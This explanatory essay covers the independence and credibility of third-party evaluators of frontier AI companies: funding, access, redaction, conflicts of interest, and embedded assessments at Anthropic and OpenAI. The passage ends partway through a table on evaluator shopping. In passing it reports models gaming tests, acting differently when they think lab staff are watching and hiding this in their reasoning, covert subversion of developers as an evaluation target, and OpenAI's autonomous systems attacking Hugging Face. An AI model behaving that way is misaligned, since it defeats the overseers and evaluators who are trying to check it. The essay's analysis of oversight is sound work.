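# Can third-party AI evaluation stay credible when evaluators depend on their clients?

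## Who evaluates AI companies, who pays, and what credibility requires

In third-party AI evaluation, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the developer's customer tests an AI model or reviews the company that develops it. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a small number of companies build. The public can do little to check those companies' safety claims because much of the evidence is confidential, including how they trained a model, how they guard it against theft, and what went wrong during internal use. An outside evaluator sees some of that evidence, or runs its own tests, and reports a conclusion for people without that access.

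Evaluators usually need something from the companies they judge. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes this to the companies' control of privileged information, which lets them largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. A company under evaluation is a client if the evaluator relies on it for fees, access or permission. A charity that tests an unreleased model for free still has a client, because it needs the developer's consent.

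### Basic terms

In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own product, as when a developer tests whether a new model could help someone make bioweapons before releasing it. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a direct stake in the purchase, as when a bank tries out a chatbot before buying it for its call centre. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is outside the transaction. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, judged how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These labels depend only on who does the examining, so they can apply to any subject. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) applies them to assessments of bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices, and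 describes coverage of these subjects as uneven.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially anything dangerous. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities that could accelerate AI research. Testing public models requires comparatively little from the developer.

An audit requires much more non-public information than a capability evaluation, because it checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. For example, an auditor might read access logs and interview engineers to learn whether a developer restricts who can copy its models, as its security policy promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such audits should cover the whole organisation, because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how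 a company makes decisions, and because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released to the public. Even a flawless capability evaluation would leave most of these risks unexamined.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes AIUC-1, a current certificate for AI agents that involves retesting every quarter. Its sponsors now offer it alongside SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls.

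People in the field use these terms loosely, which can hide a disagreement about what evaluators should do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirming existing evaluations and safety claims among the purposes of third-party assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria as well, not just validate an approach the company has already chosen. An evaluator hired only to confirm a company's claims may do honest work and still never examine the areas where the problems are.

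### The evaluators and their income

Non-profits do much of the best-known evaluation work. They include METR and Transluce, which Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* as an independent non-profit AI lab. Such organisations live mainly on donations and grants, so they don't depend on client fees, but they still need access from the companies they evaluate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which looks at evaluation in Africa, acknowledges that project funding can produce good individual evaluations, citing the work of Sunbird and Lelapa as proof. But it finds that this funding does not sustain a permanent team that follows a model through its updates and builds up expertise. The paper treats this as a structural mismatch that larger project grants alone would not fix.

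Some research organisations combine gifts with commercial income. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds tests for it, charges partners at least as much as industry consultants do and puts any profit back into its mission, mainly its public research. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, and has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data agreements with industry. One AI developer, OpenAI, paid for work on Epoch's hard mathematics test, FrontierMath. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. OpenAI can see the questions and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 questions, which Epoch withholds.

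The party that writes a test and the party that uses it can therefore have different interests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four arrangements for writing evaluations: governments write them, governments and contractors write them together, third parties write them with grants, or AI companies write them. FrontierMath doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because an outside body wrote the questions with funding from an AI company.

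Commercial companies are the newest large entrants. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, the consulting company, would evaluate its models from the inside through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years. The work includes testing the models' safeguards and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture ordinarily helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it knows how people use the models, but it also has a commercial interest in AI adoption that a charity would not have.

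Accounting and security assurance firms come to AI evaluation from examining companies' controls. The company under examination usually pays, an arrangement known in credit rating as issuer-pays. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that Desai heads, now sells accredited AI assurance. These firms know how to test whether a control works and document the result, but they have less experience with what a frontier model might do when it detects that it is being tested.

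Government institutes are publicly funded, so developers cannot pressure them by withholding fees. But these institutes are scarce. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* points out that the first wave of AI safety institutes concentrated permanent capacity in a few high-income countries. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. Public funding also exposes evaluators to political pressure, and Brundage and colleagues call for freedom from both political and commercial influence. They favour a mix of for-profit and non-profit private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone can supply the necessary expertise and agility.

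### How much of the testing is external

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, examined 75 public system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. It traced every evaluation cited in them to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, about seven per card, 68% were internal and the remaining 166 or so were external. The outside evaluators are few, the same ones recur across developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

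The money behind that layer comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap is expected in any small field, but the study found the funding significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. This concentration creates a different risk from client fees. A foundation that supports several evaluators has no obvious reason to want a favorable verdict on a particular model, but two evaluators who appear to check each other may depend on the same donor, and a change in that donor's priorities could shrink both at once.

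The study can map only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may well understate the developers' share of the funding. Because developers write the system cards, the count also omits outside investigations that no developer cites. It gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of red-teaming. The study shows that most of the tests in the safety evidence developers publish are their own, but it does not show that money altered any verdict.

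### The White House accord and its deadlines

Demand for outside evaluation is growing faster than agreement about what it should be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes third-party evaluation (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law's safety-framework rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, surveys further American proposals, from state and federal bills to industry schemes, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It is wary of them, and warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

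The most prominent commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI in general. The document is short: Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two pages, including a page of signatures. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

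1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls independently;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all of these people.

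The wording of the third layer matters most for evaluators. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the commitment to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. Desai observes that the accord leaves open who qualifies, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the commitment does leave "independent" undefined. Under this wording, a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls could later audit them, and the developer could still say that it had kept its word.

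The deadlines came on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, in which the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By then they are also to form the internal team and announce a process for implementing technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, replaces it on the December list.

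The quoted promise to hire an auditor no longer contains the word "independent", although the accord still does. Under this timetable, the auditors must be in place a month before the companies need minimum standards for the controls being audited. An auditor could use that month to press for demanding standards, or could accept whatever the client writes. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

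No regulator enforces any of this. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding but said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord's signatories could have borrowed an existing definition of independence. Eleven days before the signing, AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, had published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its minimum for independence is that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment depends on the findings. Two weeks after the signing, Anthropic, itself a signatory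 of the accord, wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the second condition is very hard to meet, since an evaluator who works inside a company relies on it for systems, data and people every day.

### Three conditions of credibility

A credible evaluation has to meet three conditions: the evaluator can find the truth, the evaluator is willing to report it, and outsiders can tell that the first two hold.

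An example with invented numbers shows the connection between them. Suppose that one model in five has a serious flaw, and that an evaluator finds such a flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it reports 90% of the flaws it finds, it exposes 72% of all flaws, and a clean report lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 6.5%. If it reports only 30% of the flaws it finds, it exposes 24% of all flaws, and a clean report lowers the estimate only to 16%. If the reader can't tell which of these two evaluators wrote the report and thinks them equally likely, the estimate falls to 11.5%. A clean report from the more candid evaluator then lowers the estimate by 8.5 percentage points instead of 13.5, a loss of more than a third, even though the evaluator has done the same work.

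AI systems are hard to evaluate accurately even when nobody pressures the evaluator. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to game the published tests. Transluce found that models behave differently depending on who they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of an AI lab, and that newer models no longer reveal in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the person. Evaluators' access is also limited, and most third-party evaluations so far have not included a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician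 who told Krywko he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that documents alone are useless, however many there are, and that auditors primarily need to talk to staff.

Evaluators' willingness to report unwelcome findings depends on the consequences. An evaluator who publishes one may lose the next contract or invitation, or face a lawsuit. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. According to Desai, the critical moment comes when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow its scope.

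Outsiders need to see enough to judge both things, and deep access can make that harder. METR's October assessment of Anthropic drew on far more internal evidence than a test of a public model could. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, which is much better than silence, but readers still have to rely largely on METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusions.

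Auditors have long distinguished independence in fact, which is actual freedom from the client's influence, from independence in appearance, which is freedom from ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt it. OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath questions may have had no effect on how Epoch AI wrote or graded them, but a reader who learns that a developer owns much of the test has reason to ask whether it did. Holding back 50 solutions partly addresses this concern, because results on those questions can be compared with results on questions whose solutions the developer has seen. An evaluator can also appear independent without being so, which is harder to detect. It might have no shares in the client, no fee from it and no other business with it, and so nothing to disclose, while its staff have spent a year working inside the company and socializing with its engineers. Lilian Edwards,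 an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors in this way was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Rules about ownership and payment mostly secure independence in appearance, since outsiders can see those ties. They help with independence in fact only to the extent that those ties are what influence the evaluator's judgment.

Four older trades also sell judgements that outsiders cannot easily check, and they have longer track records to learn from than AI evaluation does. Credit-rating agencies estimate the chance that a borrower will default, usually for a fee from the borrower. But borrowers default often enough for anyone to score an agency's record over time, whereas AI evaluators judge a few dozen models and look for disasters that may never have occurred. Management consultants need no licence, and their clients often cannot tell whether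 the advice caused the result. The advice is for the client's own use, though, while an AI evaluation matters most to people who did not commission it. Practitioners of futures studies, the organised study of possible futures, may wait decades to learn whether they were right, much like an evaluator who warns of a danger several model generations away. Unlike AI evaluators, however, they seldom judge whoever pays them. Financial auditing is the most similar in structure, because a company pays an outside firm to inspect confidential records and give an opinion that investors rely on. But auditors have accounting rules that define a correct statement, and a body of law behind them, whereas AI companies, as Cotra notes, do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

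## What AI evaluators depend on: fees, access, permission to publish and staff

Outside evaluations of AI companies tend to follow the same steps. The company selects an evaluator, the two agree on a subject, and the evaluator gets access and runs its tests. The company then reads the draft and asks for redactions, the evaluator publishes, and the company decides whether to invite the evaluator back. At each step the company controls something the evaluator needs, whether or not it also pays. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 are a useful case because some of the evaluators published the terms they had accepted.

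### The pledges of September 2026

In a September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, such as METR (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever its competitors did.

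Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it followed revelations that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, used the attack in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) to explain why outside evaluators need to start earlier. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development, or shown whether a company's monitors cover all the places where it uses a model.

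Anthropic began carrying out its pledge within about a month. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and the company was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The six-person METR team used Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

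METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic came out in early November. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own. Anthropic's pledge has already led to a public report that was more than an endorsement, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. Only later assessments can show whether access will be "ongoing".

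### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger and longer project. METR has two assessments planned, which OpenAI outlined in its own announcement. The three evaluators also differ on payment. METR's policy, set out in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is to take no compensation for its risk assessments, but it has accepted access and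 tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use of their models. Apollo generally asks clients for a fair market fee, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

METR has also evaluated OpenAI's models from outside the company. In its June post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

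| | Transluce | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date; separately, its monitoring |
| Planned work | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | Six people for four months; two public reports | Two assessments, one of them agreed only in preliminary form |
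| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | In the first stage, selected models and training checkpoints, relevant data, monitoring systems and researchers | Relevant checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from the one run |
| Payment | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | General policy: a market-rate fee that never depends on the outcome | General policy: no payment, but accepts access and tokens |
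| Publication | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | For the June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI had to approve the post |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.)

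Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public less of an outside check than the other three projects do.

### Selecting the evaluator and the subject

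OpenAI chose the four organisations, and in Transluce's case it also approves individual staff. Transluce says OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to vet people who will work near unreleased models. But the same power would let it reject an investigator it found inconvenient and cite security, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this. Mowshowitz, who criticises the terms, calls the four evaluators credible and their investigations valuable.

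OpenAI had also said what it wanted outsiders to examine well before it named them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that the company had published four areas of work and seven principles for assessors. Letting the developer set the agenda saves effort, since it knows where its systems are weak. But the agenda may leave out a weakness that the developer has overlooked or would prefer to leave alone.

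In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it goes. But the first phase covers only one training run, so METR could do its work well and still miss a problem in another run.

Scope matters even more for Apollo because of the claims it is to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim about internal use, but confirming it would require a nearly complete view of how OpenAI uses its models.

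Suppose the records of internal use contain five attempts at subversion, and the evaluator would recognise any that it saw. If it sees a random tenth of the records, the chance that it misses all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If it sees a random half, the chance falls to about 3%. If the company picks the records instead, even with no wish to hide anything, the evaluator can't calculate the chance without knowing how the company picked them.

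### Access and the dispute with Apollo

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This disclosure gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse lightly. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

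Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are fair, but OpenAI didn't explain in its reply why Altman had promised employee-like access two months earlier.

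The evaluator also depends on the client for the material it tests. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR received two versions of the model, the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide for assessors and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR ran its own set of software tasks, but OpenAI supplied the models and much of the background information. An evaluator must therefore trust that the version it tests is the one the company uses, or find a way to check.

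In early December, Apollo and OpenAI argued publicly about the limits on access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging in its memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's scope.

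The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI could have meant to start with limited access and widen it later, and its announcement had promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The dispute does show that the two sides were still bargaining over access nearly three weeks after OpenAI had announced the assessment and taken credit for it. Apollo's main leverage was its ability to complain in public, and OpenAI objected when it did.

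### What employees can tell an evaluator

Employees can tell an evaluator what the documents leave out. At OpenAI, Apollo's evaluators can speak to people on a pre-approved list. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list.

Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also needs formal attestation from OpenAI before it can publish what it learns from employees, unless it can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The requirement is sensible because an engineer's passing remark may be wrong. But an employee with something awkward to report now knows that OpenAI will probably hear about the conversation, and that publication may depend on OpenAI's cooperation.

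This concern became more concrete within weeks of Altman's pledge, when OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni amid accusations that they had shared information with METR. In an open letter responding to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny having knowingly gone beyond the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

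Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The letter says that this work was unprecedented, that OpenAI developed its internal rules as the investigation went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni had dealt with outside parties on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable, and reports removing sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had permission to access an executive's email for recruiting and, according to the letter, later asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. After accidentally clicking on a sensitive email, Wang told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

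This is the researchers' own account and cannot settle whether they broke OpenAI's rules. But the effect on evaluators doesn't depend entirely on who was right. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably share less than they could, and an evaluator may get polite, careful answers from people who would have been franker a few months earlier. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take the company little effort and would help it enforce whatever confidentiality it does need.

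### Review, redaction and publication

The client usually reads an evaluator's draft before it is published. The September principles that Constantin reports include giving OpenAI time to fix the problems found before publication. Security researchers have long given software makers similar notice, because a public description of an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay can also let a company release a product or prepare its response before the public hears of the problem.

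Redaction is harder to limit. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". An embedded evaluator is there to find non-public information, so this ground could cover most of the evidence that makes embedding worthwhile. Apollo's terms are better on one point, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But the evidence behind such a finding may well be confidential, and OpenAI can still ask for its removal on that ground.

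Both evaluators can tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the agreement. Such disclosures keep readers from mistaking missing information for a finding of no problems, but they don't reveal what was left out, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

One of Transluce's restrictions goes further than redaction. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. If it found that the internal model deceived its users more often than any released model, it could not publish that result. The full, unredacted findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions there. This is a safeguard, because management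 cannot simply suppress the findings. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and people outside OpenAI would have no direct way to learn what it had read or whether it had acted.

METR worked under similar constraints on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information with METR, which then wrote each company a private report. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

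A company may use such powers lightly. In an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions or its tone as a result of that check. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An informal understanding depends on both sides' willingness to keep it, which a seriously damaging finding would test.

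The pilots are also short, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. Those lengths are reasonable for a trial, but the findings can quickly go out of date at a company that changes its models and internal tools every few weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Payment in money and in kind

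Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. This removes a source of pressure, because Transluce will not lose income if OpenAI dislikes the report. But OpenAI still provides the computing, devices, desks and models, as well as permission to be on site.

METR's policy leaves it in much the same position. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so an organisation given millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financially independent just because it refuses cash. The objection has some force when METR uses the tokens for its wider research. It is weaker when METR uses them to test the donor's own model, because they then cover a cost of the evaluation and leave METR no richer. If companies charged full price for tokens, evaluators would have to raise more money elsewhere or run fewer tests.

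Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a philanthropy whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof of this.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should earn a fair income, as professionals do in established industries. It refuses work where pay depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses any staff member with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. These rules prevent a client from offering a bonus for a good verdict, but they don't remove the wish to keep a paying client. Apollo, like some other evaluators, also sells a product to AI users.

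An evaluator can test a model without taking fees from the developer or asking its permission if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. METR labels most entries in its list of past evaluations as partnerships with the developer, including its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The entries labelled "No company involvement" include three that cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights. METR needs the developer's consent to evaluate unreleased models or a company's internal practices, however it funds itself.

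Funding can also come with conditions on what the recipient may disclose, as it did for Epoch AI's mathematics test, FrontierMath. Epoch announced the test in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Some of the mathematicians who had written questions had not known about the funding, which drew wide attention in January 2025 after a post on the online forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch then explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around o3's launch, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Until OpenAI's role was disclosed, readers of the December result had no reason to take it into account.

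Ownership can also tie an evaluator to a client's competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026) raises this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* but notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Unlike a client's fee, such a tie could bias the evaluator against the client, since the investor might gain from an unfavourable report on its competitor.

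### Friends, former colleagues and future employers

An evaluator's staff may have personal ties to a client even if the client pays the evaluator nothing. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges praises the disclosure's candour but thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed the same rule.

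Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked, studied or lived with one another. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include expertise in how evaluations go wrong, which people often acquire at AI companies or close to them. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI. Banning all such ties would leave very few qualified people, at least for now. That is a good reason to tolerate some ties, even though they are not harmless. The accountant's rule still seems right for partners and close friends of the people whose work is being reviewed.

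Evaluators' future jobs may matter more than their past friendships. Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's recent assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, because the question covers only current work. Bak-Coleman found other cases that the question doesn't cover. One researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI. Another consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model.

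None of these cases shows that anyone softened a finding, but they do show that the question is too narrow by the standards of other fields. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", so the company at least recognises that staff moving between evaluators and clients is a problem. A waiting period would be most useful for evaluators on non-profit salaries, because a job offer from the client could be worth far more to them than any fee their employer has turned down.

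### Whether the client will invite the evaluator back

Gyges also argues that, even if METR's staff had no friends at Anthropic, they would still know that the company can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot send its government supervisors away. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. On this view, Amodei's comparison with banking was badly misleading, and Gyges even calls it a malicious lie.

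That accusation goes beyond the evidence. Gyges wrote in mid-September, before METR's team had started work at Anthropic, and METR has since published an assessment that worried people in the field. Still, Gyges is right about the difference in power. The evaluators' client compared them to bank supervisors, but METR's warning about formal oversight makes clear that it does not claim that authority, and Transluce states that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight.

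A company can also influence current evaluations through the prospect of future access, without making any threat. Bak-Coleman thinks a disclosure standard cannot address this, since an evaluator may hold back simply to make the next invitation more likely. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much more limited access. OpenAI included METR in its November programme, so the first fear has not come true. The second seems closer to what has happened, although OpenAI says the access will grow.

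OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details. Transluce has no fee at stake, but it will probably be finishing its report on the pilot just as OpenAI decides how much access to give it for the next assessment.

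## How dependence changes a verdict: shopping, catering and unconscious bias

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might deliberately soften its report, which economists call catering. It might also favour the client without noticing. Or the client might collect several honest reports and publish only the most favourable, which is one form of evaluator shopping. A rule that stops one of these may do nothing about the others. For instance, getting rid of every dishonest evaluator would not stop shopping.

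### How honest reports mislead when the client picks one

Suppose several evaluators score the same model, and each score equals the model's true score plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. They average zero, so no evaluator is biased. The company then publishes only the highest score.

With two evaluators, the higher error equals the average of the two errors plus half the gap between them. That average is zero in the long run, so the published score is too high by half the average gap. For normally distributed errors, the gap averages 2s/√π, or about 1.13s, so the excess is about 0.56s. It grows to about 0.85s with three evaluators and 1.16s with five, then more slowly, reaching about 2s with 27.

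In an example with invented numbers, a test measures how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's true score is 70, customers insist on at least 75, and s is 5 points.

| Evaluations the company obtains | Average published score | Chance that the published score is 75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 72.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 74.2 | 40% |
| 5 | 75.8 | 58% |

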